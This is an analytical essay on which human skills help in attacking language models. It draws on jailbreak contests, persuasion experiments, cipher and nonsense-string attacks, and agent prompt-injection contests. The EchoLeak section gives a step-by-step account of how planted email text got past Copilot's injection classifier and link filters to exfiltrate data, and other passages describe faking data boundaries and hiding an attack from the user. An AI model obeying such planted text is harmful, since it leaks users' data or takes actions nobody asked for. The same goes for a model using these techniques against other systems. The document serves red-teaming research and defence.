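On the third day of its public challenge, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Participants first passed all eight levels three days later. The money may have attracted stronger attackers or persuaded people to keep going, or participants may have just needed more time. The same prize can mean more to a student than to a well-paid engineer, so two equally skilled groups might put in very different amounts of effort.

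Practice on language models is probably the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Tagliabue was among the winners of HackAPrompt in 2023 and passed Anthropic's test in 2025, which suggests a lasting skill and not just luck. But someone who does well in one contest has a good reason to keep practising, so their original background may account for little of their result in the next.

According to Forbes, Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, entered more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. Any table of successful red teamers would list Bettridge as a security professional, but we can't tell how much of that success came from security experience and how much from practice on the challenges.

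### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare how often people with and without a classical hacking background succeed against the same language model. None appears to make that comparison for social engineers either.

The closest study is still *Don't Listen To Me*, in which people who considered themselves knowledgeable about jailbreaking did better than novices. It wasn't a contest, and participants could make as many attempts as they liked, so the experts' higher total scores may partly reflect longer sessions. Much of what they knew also seems to have come from other people's work, since 41 of the 46 experts imitated existing jailbreaks to some extent.

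*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) relates entrants' expertise to their individual scores, an analysis also needed for contests on attacking models. However, it covers a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), a hacking competition in which solving a task yields a secret string worth points, and the entrants used AI to help them. The highest scores went to people who reported high expertise in both AI and CTFs. Among those with high AI expertise but low CTF expertise, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither, 85% solved at most one challenge.

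If anything, this is transfer in the opposite direction, from knowing AI to succeeding at hacking, and the AI may have done much of the hacking. The study also shows that attendance at past CTFs can be a misleading measure of experience. Eight of the ten top scorers had attended at most two earlier CTFs, and four of those eight had attended none, so a sign-up form that recorded only attendance would have classed most of the best entrants as beginners.

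Contests on attacking models could collect such data fairly easily. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will receive data from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, and can use it to advise on the design of future contests.

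Organisers could ask about background and practice at sign-up, and keep the records of entrants who never got past the first level.

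## Whether models fall for what people fall for

We can't tell from contest records whether people who are good at persuasion have an edge. But researchers can test part of the persuasion view without knowing anything about the attackers, by sending models messages that sway people. If models have inherited human weaknesses, appeals that work on people should work on models, the ones that work best on people should also work best on models, and messages that mean nothing to people should fail.

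### The Wharton experiments

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups persuasive appeals under seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (people do what others do) and unity (people favour those who share their identity). Cialdini and researchers at the Wharton business school have twice tested all seven on language models.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, by asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. For each principle of persuasion, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. In the authority pair, for example, the user mentions a man who promised that the model would help. He is a world-famous AI developer in the persuasive prompt and knows nothing about AI in the control. Over 28,000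 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

The main study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each prompt asked for help making one of six regulated substances, such as an opioid or an anabolic steroid. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with in a pilot, so the results don't cover requests that models always refuse. They ran every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Persuasion raised compliance, including partial answers, from 35.3% to 51.3%.

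| Principle | What the persuasive version changed in the published example | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Marie Curie asks the question, not a stranger | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's earlier explanations | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user copied out notes for the model by hand instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% |
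| Scarcity | A request in data format includes a countdown to a reboot | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | The user adds that students commonly look for different methods | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | The model's "sister" asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% |

Each principle raised compliance on each of the three models, and 19 of these 21 increases were statistically significant. Some increases were much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton (2026), the school's own publication, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when a stranger asked about a steroid and 66% of the time when a sister did.

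The average gain in compliance from persuasion fell from 39 points in the preliminary study to 16 in the main one. Newer models are probably harder to persuade, but the two studies also used different requests and scoring. Size may matter too. In a pilot with GPT-4o, a larger relative of the first model, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the conversations. In the rest, the model complied or refused almost regardless of the wording.

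Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (*Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, 2026) that newer models sometimes recognise a tactic and then comply much less. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". People also resist tactics they recognise. To get round this, the researchers hid the reboot countdown in a long list of dull technical details. A social engineer would know to make time pressure look natural, but probably wouldn't think to put it in machine-readable data.

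So the first prediction holds, at least for requests that a model already sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses.

### Compared with simply asking

In the published example, the control for commitment is the question with no story around it. It got an answer 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts for four of the seven principles: authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. On average, an attacker would have done better by asking the question directly than by using any of those four.

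This doesn't contradict the researchers' finding that an appeal raises compliance compared with a similar prompt that lacks it. But the rest of the prompt also has an effect. A scene in which someone asks a chemistry student how to make a controlled drug seems to lower compliance, and mentioning Marie Curie only partly offsets that. These are averages, and a particular model may differ, as Haiku's response to the sister suggests.

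The older model was even more sensitive to wording. Across the seven control prompts in the preliminary study, none of which was meant to persuade, its compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. It complied with the bare request for an insult 18.8% of the time. The control prompt for social proof included the claim that only 8% of language models had agreed to insult the user. This should have discouraged a model that follows the crowd, but the model complied 90.4% of the time. Perhaps it responded to the mention of a study, or to the user's assurance that the insult was fine.

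Meincke and colleagues wrote only one pair of prompts per principle. Running a prompt 500 times gives a precise estimate for that prompt but not for the principle, since a different appeal to authority might have worked much better or not at all. The researchers warn against using their results to rank the principles.

### Which appeals work best

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from the social sciences and trained a model to use them to rewrite harmful requests. Against GPT-3.5, logical appeals and endorsements from authorities were among the most effective techniques, while threats generally did poorly.

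In a second test, with 50 harmful requests, the rewritten prompts eventually worked for at least 92% of them on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They never worked on two early Claude models in a shorter test of three rounds. The prompts worked sooner on GPT-4 than on the weaker GPT-3.5, which Zeng and colleagues suggest may be because a more capable model understands an argument better. The later Wharton results suggest the opposite, so there may be no simple relationship between a model's ability and its resistance to persuasion.

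*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 520 harmful requests rewritten according to Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion. Appeals to authority worked best of the seven on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but worst on Llama 3. Scarcity worked best on three models. Because the rankings differ between models, they can't all match the human ranking, whatever that is. None of these studies also tested its messages on people, so a direct comparison is still missing.

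The rankings also depend on how researchers turn a principle into a prompt. Commitment had the largest effect in the main Wharton study, but it ranked fifth or sixth of seven on every model that Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested. This is probably because the Wharton researchers first got the model to grant a smaller request, while the other study only rewrote a single message.

The same thing happened with the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, is refused and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment, it raised people's compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%. Zeng and colleagues put the technique in a single message, with no refusal in between, and it ranked near the bottom. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) had nine models refuse a large request before receiving the smaller one.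 The smaller request was for an opinion, such as which institution of a certain type deserved a particular criticism. The larger one demanded a complete ranking and insisted that it was objectively correct.

The technique raised Claude Opus 5's compliance from 29.3% to 65.8% and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.7% to 1.7%. It raised compliance on four of the five Anthropic models and lowered it on the fifth and on OpenAI's and Google's largest models. None of the replies mentioned a persuasion tactic, so there is no sign that the models it failed on had recognized it. A separate test used requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and the technique produced no significant gain on any model.

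Experience with people is therefore a poor guide to which appeal to try. A social engineer who had seen the technique work on Opus 5 and then used it on Gemini would have done much worse than someone who made the same request without it.

### Messages that would move nobody

Some attacks hide a request in a cipher, a rare language or odd formatting, and this disguise alone can sometimes stop a model from refusing. A cashier who received a coded request for the money in the till would either fail to read it or decode it and refuse, because the code gives the cashier no reason to agree.

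One explanation is that safety training covers a smaller range of text than the training before it. A model first learns ciphers and dozens of languages from a huge amount of raw text. It then learns to refuse from far fewer examples, most of which Huxiu describes as plainly worded. The model may therefore understand a disguised request well enough to answer it, without having learned to refuse requests in that form. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) classes attacks that use ciphers and rare languages as "mismatched generalization", meaning that the model's abilities extend to more kinds of text than its refusals do.

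When a disguised request gets through, it looks more like a gap in input handling than persuasion, because the attacker hasn't offered an argument or changed what the request means. A web tester would recognise the problem from filters that check text before another part of the program decodes it. The analogy is loose, because a model has no separate harm check that developers could move to after the decoding. They can add more examples to the training, but they can't list every possible disguise.

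Reports of these attacks have often exaggerated their success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They found more generally that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make a model's answers worse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* points out that ciphers and rare languages may become a greater threat as models get better at handling them. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so newer ones may not give such poor answers.

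Other attacks add a string of nonsense, found by computer search, that would not trick a person into handing over a password. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces part of the effect on models to particular tokens in these strings, which suppress internal features that the model relies on to refuse.

In tests by Zeng and colleagues, nonsense strings and persuasion each worked for 86% of requests on GPT-3.5 in the same number of rounds. On GPT-4, persuasion worked for 88% and nonsense strings for none. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues found persuasive prompts more successful than nonsense strings on all six of their models. But nonsense strings are easy to filter out because they are so improbable as text, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added defences by the time they tested GPT-4, so these results don't show that persuasion exploits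 a deeper flaw.

The second prediction fails because messages that are meaningless to people work on some models. This shows that models have weaknesses people lack, but they could still have human weaknesses too.

### Repetition, unfamiliar wording or imitation

The success of persuasive prompts has at least three possible explanations. A model may imitate how people respond to such appeals in its training text. Alternatively, the new wording may take the request outside the range of examples that the model learned to refuse, in which case an emotional appeal works for much the same reason as a cipher. Or perhaps almost any rewording works occasionally, and researchers have tried many.

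Repetition is the easiest explanation to check. Zeng and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of 40 prompts for each request and counted the request as a success if any prompt worked. With 400 independent tries, prompts that each worked only about 0.6% of the time would succeed at least once for 92% of requests, so a high success rate is compatible with prompts that rarely work. To rule out repetition, the researchers would have had to send each plain request 400 times as well.

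Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues compared one plain attempt with the best of seven persuasive ones, and their figures allow a rough correction. If a share *p* of plain requests succeeds on the first try, seven fresh tries should succeed for at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^7 of them. (The true figure would be lower if some requests are much harder than others.)

| Model | Plain request, one try | Most that seven plain tries should achieve | Best of seven persuasive versions |
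|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 3 | 20% | 79% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21% | 81% | 66% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 14% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 5% | 29% |

Repetition could explain the whole gain on the first three models, but the rewriting must have contributed to the gain on the last three. Persistence alone also achieved little in a control experiment in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, where a model without special reasoning training tried to talk other models into harmful answers. Only four of 900 replies got the highest harm score.

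The Wharton researchers ran both prompts in each pair equally often and reported the share of runs that worked, so extra attempts can't explain their results. But they adjusted their wording until it got past newer models, so their 16-point gain may be larger than a typical first attempt at persuasion would produce.

Separating imitation from the effect of unfamiliar wording is harder. It requires a control prompt that is as unusual as the persuasive one but makes no appeal, and the Wharton pairs nearly provide one. The "sister" and "stranger" prompts describe almost the same odd scene, so its strangeness can't explain a jump from 6% to 66%. The model seems to respond to the relationship, as a person might.

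Other results favour unfamiliar wording as the explanation. The control prompts in the preliminary study made no deliberate appeal, yet their results differed from one another by far more than the average effect of persuasion. Zeng and colleagues had a model paraphrase their successful persuasive prompts before sending them to the target, and the success rate fell from 92–94% to 34–60%. In their published example, the paraphrase kept the emotional appeal. Some drop was likely anyway, because they had chosen only prompts that had already worked. They also found that defences designed against persuasion helped against other attacks, which would make sense if all these attacks exploit the same gap in training.

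Even if models do imitate people, it isn't clear who is being persuaded. Several of the Wharton prompts tell the model that it is a chemistry student and then describe the person who approaches, such as a sister. The model may be working out what that student would do for a sister, as a novelist works out what a character would do. In that case, the prompt would not have persuaded the assistant itself, but any recipe it gave would still be real.

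*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that whether a model imitates a human weakness can depend on how the prompt describes the task. In Solomon Asch's famous experiment, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and they went along with it about a third of the time. Bose gave three open models a text version. When the prompt presented it as a routine group task, the models almost never followed the group. When the prompt called it a replication of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer, while two Llama models still almost never did. So a model can reproduce a well-known human weakness when the prompt names the experiment, even if it doesn't normally have that weakness. The Wharton prompts don't name the principle they use, so this kind of imitation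 can't fully explain their results.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if it is told that people in a survey said it should, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. The two messages should be about equally unusual, so the difference favours imitation as the explanation. But in their own preliminary study, telling the model that 92% of language models had complied, rather than 8%, slightly increased insults, from 90.4% to 95.8%. The difference between surveys may hold only for some models.

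Jordan's controls help explain why techniques that take more than one message work. Asking an ordinary factual question before the request lowered compliance on all nine models, so an earlier exchange alone doesn't explain these techniques' success. Every model also complied more often when the request was a retreat from one it had just refused than when it had refused something unrelated. People's compliance in the 1975 experiment similarly depended on a real concession. Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with what they have just said, which could also explain why commitment worked so well in the Wharton study.

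| Study | Compared with the plain request? | Similar wording without the appeal? | Equal numbers of attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | No | Only roughly, and only against other attacks |
| Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2026 | Only for commitment | Yes, except for commitment | Yes |
| Jordan | Yes | No, but it varied the earlier exchange | Yes |

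Repetition probably accounts for much of the highest success rates, and unfamiliar wording for much of the variation between prompts. Imitation is the best explanation for the sister prompt and perhaps for some of the other matched pairs. If these explanations are right, a social engineer has useful ideas about what to try, but would have to test each model to find out that the sister prompt works so much better than a compliment, or that the bare question works better than the Marie Curie prompt. Experience with deceiving people would not have let them predict either result.

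## How the required skill changes from chatbot to defended application

The security, persuasion and reverse-engineering views may each be right about a different kind of target. Someone who wants a forbidden recipe from a chatbot may only have to get past the model's training. Someone who wants a company's files also has to get them out of the company's systems. The table applies this idea to four targets, and its last column is a hypothesis.

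| Target | What counts as success | Skill most likely to hold an attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| Bare chatbot | A forbidden answer that is detailed and correct | Finding a wording that works, by persuasion or repetition |
| Chatbot behind guardrails | The same answer, despite filters on the request and the reply | Experimenting to find out which layer is refusing |
| Agent that reads untrusted documents | An action the user didn't ask for, preferably unnoticed | Making planted text pass for something other than data |
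| Application with accounts and permissions | Data that reaches the attacker, or a lasting change on the server | Knowing how web software moves data and checks permissions |

With a bare chatbot, the attacker sees each reply at once and can try again with almost no effort. Persuasion can help, as the prompt about a sister showed, but so can asking many times. The criminals in the Talos logs mostly just claimed to have permission. For a dangerous request, the attacker may also need knowledge that none of the three trades teaches, such as enough chemistry to tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one.

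### From easy bypasses to layered defences

In September 2025 the bug-bounty company HackerOne and Hack The Box, which runs hacking exercises, held a ten-day contest with 11 tasks of varying difficulty. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the logs. In some tasks, players had to get a chatbot to reveal hidden data or a secret code. In others, they had to get past a filter or make a support system give a ticket the wrong priority. The last task was to extract private performance reviews from an assistant that restricted access by role.

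Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one task, and the researchers call these players active. Of these, 213 (98.2%) solved the introductory task and 74 (34.1%) solved the last one. The hardest of the other tasks involved a censorship filter, and 133 active players (61%) solved it.

The 98% solve rate for the introductory task is high partly because players had to solve something to count as active, and this task was the easiest. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 287 registrants tried and failed. The 34% solve rate for the last task is low partly because 47 active players never opened it. Of the 170 who did, 44% solved it.

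Most active players did well. The median player solved ten of the 11 tasks, and a third (72) solved all of them. Bozdemir and colleagues nevertheless describe a split between an elite who solved everything and many players who solved very little. The sharpest divide was at the last task, since 51 players solved every task except that one. Of the 46 players who tried it after solving fewer than ten tasks, only one succeeded.

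So layered defences stopped many people who could beat simpler ones. It is harder to tell why some players succeeded, because the paper has no data on their backgrounds and persistence would produce much the same pattern as skill. None of the tasks involved exploiting code, so a web tester's knowledge of databases or browsers would have helped little. But the last task was about access control, and working out whom a system trusts is a large part of web testing. Some teams also solved that task without using the review-storage feature that the designers had built into it. Security testers habitually look for routes that the designers didn't plan, though players without that training may have found this one just as easily.

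The researchers report that disguising a request, for example by encoding it, reliably got past filters, but they give no counts. This fits the idea that experimenting helps players get past guardrails, because a player has to find disguises that the filter misses but the model can still interpret.

### Is "social-engineering the model" easier?

*Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, by Bozdemir and Bertollo, divides the tasks into two kinds. Players solved output-manipulation tasks, such as changing a ticket's priority, 82.5% of the time on average, and data-extraction tasks 74.6% of the time. The organisers list this difference among their top findings and take it as a sign that "social-engineering the model" is easier than extracting protected content.

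The comparison uses only two output-manipulation tasks and nine extraction tasks, including the notoriously hard last task. Without that task, the extraction average rises to about 80%, and the gap shrinks from eight points to about three. The extraction tasks also include the easiest one in the contest, and their results ranged from 34% to 98%. With that much variation, a three-point gap could easily come from how hard the designers made each task.

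The labels don't separate the skills either. Two of the extraction tasks required players to trick an AI gatekeeper into revealing a code. Social engineers do much the same to help desks, whereas changing a ticket's priority is less like social engineering. A fairer test would use one support chatbot with the same defences for everyone, and ask half the players to change a ticket's priority and half to make the chatbot reveal the ticket's text. Even then, a difference would show which goal is easier, not whether people with experience of deceiving others do better.

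### Planting text for an agent

In an indirect injection, the attacker often can't talk to the agent and has to rely on planted text. Two of Gray Swan's large contests provide data on these attacks.

The 2025 challenge, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, had 22 models and 44 scenarios, and entrants broke every model on every type of target behaviour. Some scenarios involved direct attacks and others indirect ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives these average success rates:

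| What the agent did wrong | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Pursued a goal against its guidelines | 7.0% | Not tested |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The overall average across both kinds of attack is 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The table must therefore use a different basis, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than the exact figures. The direct and indirect scenarios also involved different requests, so planting the attack may not explain the whole gap.

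Kameron Bettridge, the Blizzard security engineer who tied for the most successes in the contest with 924, had the opposite experience. Bettridge told Croft, in an interview in *Agent Red-Teaming*, that indirect attacks were much harder than direct ones. In one scenario, the attacker controlled a product description and had to make a shopping assistant reveal its system prompt. Bettridge spent several hours on a cover story about a software test, and it worked on every model except those in one family.

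Bettridge then started again with a smaller test of whether the model would treat text in the description as if the user had written it. Bettridge faked the end of the description and added an invented user message asking the assistant to use an arbitrary name. The assistant used the name. This harmless result showed that the disguise worked, and the real attack followed within ten minutes.

All three older trades contributed here. Faking the end of a data field comes from web exploitation, and a reverse engineer would use the same kind of harmless test to check a new guess. The final attack also needed a false claim of authorisation, which is social engineering. Wyatt Walls, another top player, worked more like Bettridge than Croft's descriptions suggest. Croft presents Walls as a "social-engineering playwright" in contrast to Bettridge, but Walls's attack on an email assistant also faked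 the end of the email and invented a conversation after it. Walls knew the name of the tool to call because an earlier attack had leaked the system prompt.

### What 272,000 attacks had in common

Gray Swan's later contest, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed in March 2026, dealt only with indirect attacks. It had 41 scenarios for agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep its final reply from giving this away. All 13 models failed at least sometimes:

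| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The table shows five of the 13, including the most and least resistant. Attacks succeeded most often on agents that used tools (4.8%), then on those that operated a computer (3.1%) and those that wrote code (2.5%).

Dziemian and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in each attempt, with four labels on average. Some of these tactics resemble older trades:

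| Tactic | Success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning, written as if by the model | 4.3% | 13,878 |
| Fake boundaries between pieces of text | 4.0% | 56,603 |
| Promised rewards or threatened punishments | 4.0% | 6,575 |
| Claims that others approve | 3.5% | 15,137 |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 3.4% | 111,270 |
| Encoded or hidden text | 3.4% | 24,829 |
| Urgency | 3.3% | 64,244 |
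| Emotional appeals and rapport | 1.6% | 1,152 |

The success rates are weak evidence that technical skill matters more than charm. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate and emotional appeals the lowest, but emotional appeals account for only about 18 successes, and promises and threats did as well as fake boundaries. If a successful attempt combines fake boundaries with a threat, it counts as a success for both tactics. The 50 busiest participants also produced about 88% of the activity, so a tactic's rate partly reflects who preferred to use it.

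All but three tactics on the full list had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, whereas the weakest model was 17 times as easy to attack as the strongest. An attacker would have gained much more by choosing a weaker model than by choosing a better tactic.

Breaking the more resistant models seemed to take better ideas. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had broken Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A single participant contributed all 63 versions of it in the sample. Someone copying the template would have needed far less skill than the person who found it.

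The contest left out some of the work that would favour classical hackers. Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would often have to discover which tools an agent has and what it is working on, much as a penetration tester starts with reconnaissance. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their guardrails, so the results cover models in agents but not complete products.

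Newer models are often harder to hijack. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect injections. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some situations resist repeated attempts, so persistence alone helps an attacker less than this calculation predicts.

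The same model can be more vulnerable in one setting than in another. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. Recognising which kind of product is exposed may therefore help an attacker more than writing slightly better prompts.

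### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this data by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open it or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot would fetch the email along with other relevant material, and its answer would send a secret to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, that May.

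*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim's researchers got past each obstacle. The last column below is an interpretation.

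| Obstacle | How the attack got past it | Knowledge it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier looked for prompt injections | The email addressed its instructions to the human reader and never mentioned AI | Language |
| Copilot fetched only text relevant to the question | The email repeated the instructions under headings on many office topics | How search systems for models work |
| The secret had to get into the answer | The email asked for the most sensitive information available, as part of a web address | Language |
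| A filter removed links to outside sites | The link used a less common format that the filter didn't recognise | Web |
| The employee might not click a link | The answer contained an image, which the browser fetches automatically | Web |
| The browser loaded images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf | Web |
| The answer might cite the strange email | The email asked its reader not to mention it, for compliance reasons | Language |

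Three of the seven steps relied on language and three on ordinary web knowledge. The remaining step, which concerned search, was close to reverse engineering, since the researchers were guessing at a hidden mechanism and testing the guess on a substitute. They theorized that small spelling changes could make one passage look like many different ones to the search system. They confirmed part of this on a public model from OpenAI, but they didn't know which system Copilot used, so they settled for the office headings.

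Official risk categories don't separate the skills so neatly. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) match the attack's steps to two risk lists, one for language-model applications and one for web applications, and nearly every step has an entry on both. For instance, they class the request not to mention the email as a logging failure on the web list. The lists classify what went wrong rather than the skill used, and an attacker can cause a logging failure by writing one polite sentence.

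### What each specialist would have missed

A social engineer could probably have written the email. The instructions had to sound like something a colleague might send, and social engineers are used to making office requests that come with a reason. Copilot might then have found the secret and put it in a link. But the filter would have removed the link, leaving the secret on the employee's screen. The social engineer might not have known why nothing arrived, because an outsider can't tell a failure at the filter from a failure at the browser.

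A web tester working alone might have found the gap in the link filter and the approved service that fetched other addresses, since web testers look for both kinds of weakness. But neither would have exposed any data without an email that Copilot would obey, because no secret would have been in the address. The tester's first attempt might well have been a blunt command to the assistant, which Reddy and Gujral say the classifier would have caught.

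The gap in web security skills looks harder to fill than the gap in language skills. Ravia writes that the researchers got past the classifier "easily" by addressing the human reader, but that finding a suitable Microsoft service took "tedious digging". On this account, a web tester who had to learn to write a plausible email was closer to the complete attack than a social engineer who had to learn about browser security. But Ravia has led and taught vulnerability research, so the language steps may have seemed easy because the team had already practised on models. This is also only one attack, described by a company that sells protection against such attacks.

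A good social engineer might have needed less web knowledge for this attack. The researchers' first complete version required the employee to click a link, and a later one required the employee to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site. The researchers used their web knowledge to remove the need for persuasion, which made the attack more reliable and much harder for an employee to notice.

Ravia considers the attack new enough to name its central step an "LLM scope violation", in which an outsider's text makes the model use data the outsider has no right to see. Willison (2025) thinks the pattern is old and needs no new term. Ravia's own comparison is to a low-privilege program that gets a privileged one to fetch something for it, which is a version of the confused deputy problem. Someone trained in application security would probably have recognised the danger before seeing the email.

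EchoLeak also suggests a correction to the proposal in the first table. An application adds requirements such as web exploitation, but the attacker still has to persuade the model to comply. A specialist who can get past every layer but one may gain nothing, so a mixed team should have its greatest advantage against complete applications.

How much each layer adds depends on what the product can do. A related attack, Shadowleak, targeted ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how an email with hidden instructions told the agent to find private data and visit a web address that contained the data. The agent could browse the web itself, so the attacker didn't need to get an image past a browser's restrictions. A social engineer with a little technical knowledge would have had a much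 better chance there than against Copilot. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

When defenders close such exits, attackers need more web skill again. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes an attack on a mode of ChatGPT that restricts what the product can do. The attack got data out through a flaw, since patched, in how ChatGPT previewed HTML. Other recent attacks combine web hacking with manipulation of the model, much as EchoLeak did. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how researchers at the security company Varonis questioned Copilot about itself, then attacked it using malicious web addresses and false entries in its stored memory.

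## What makes one AI model good at attacking another

The missing comparison between people's abilities and their success at attacking models is much easier to make when the attackers are models too. Researchers can test each model at length in every subject, then have every attacker face every target with the same instructions and number of tries. Unlike people, models don't practise outside the test or drop out because the prize is too small. The results can show which abilities go with success, but concluding that the same abilities matter in people takes a further argument.

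### More than 600 pairings

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, covering 29 targets. Each attacker had up to 25 tries to get its target to answer each of 50 harmful requests. Its attack success rate (ASR) was the share of requests the target answered.

The attackers used four methods that imitate human red teamers. In these attacks, a model receives a goal and advice on how to pursue it, then writes messages to the target in ordinary language. It usually sees the replies and can adjust its next message. Models with safety training often refuse to do such work, which would make a capable model look like a poor attacker, so the researchers first retrained attackers to remove their refusals.

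The main measure of general ability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects that include law, chemistry, psychology and computer science. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, but success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. Scores in social sciences such as psychology correlated most strongly with success. The researchers conclude that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

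This is the closest any large comparison of attackers has come to directly supporting the persuasion view. The paper first appeared in May 2025 as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, but the February 2026 revision replaced "laws" with "trends", a slightly more cautious description of the regularity.

### The capability gap

The trend takes the form of an equation that relates an attacker's success to the difference between its exam score and the target's. A plain subtraction of scores would treat a rise from 50% to 55% like a rise from 90% to 95%, although the second halves the number of wrong answers. The researchers therefore convert each score *x* with the logit function, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

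logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, a score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, and a score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.9. The capability gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the equation, fitted separately for each target, is

logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*

The slope *k* determines how much an attacker gains from being more capable. The constant *b* determines how often an attacker succeeds when its score equals the target's, so it reflects how well defended that target is for its level of ability.

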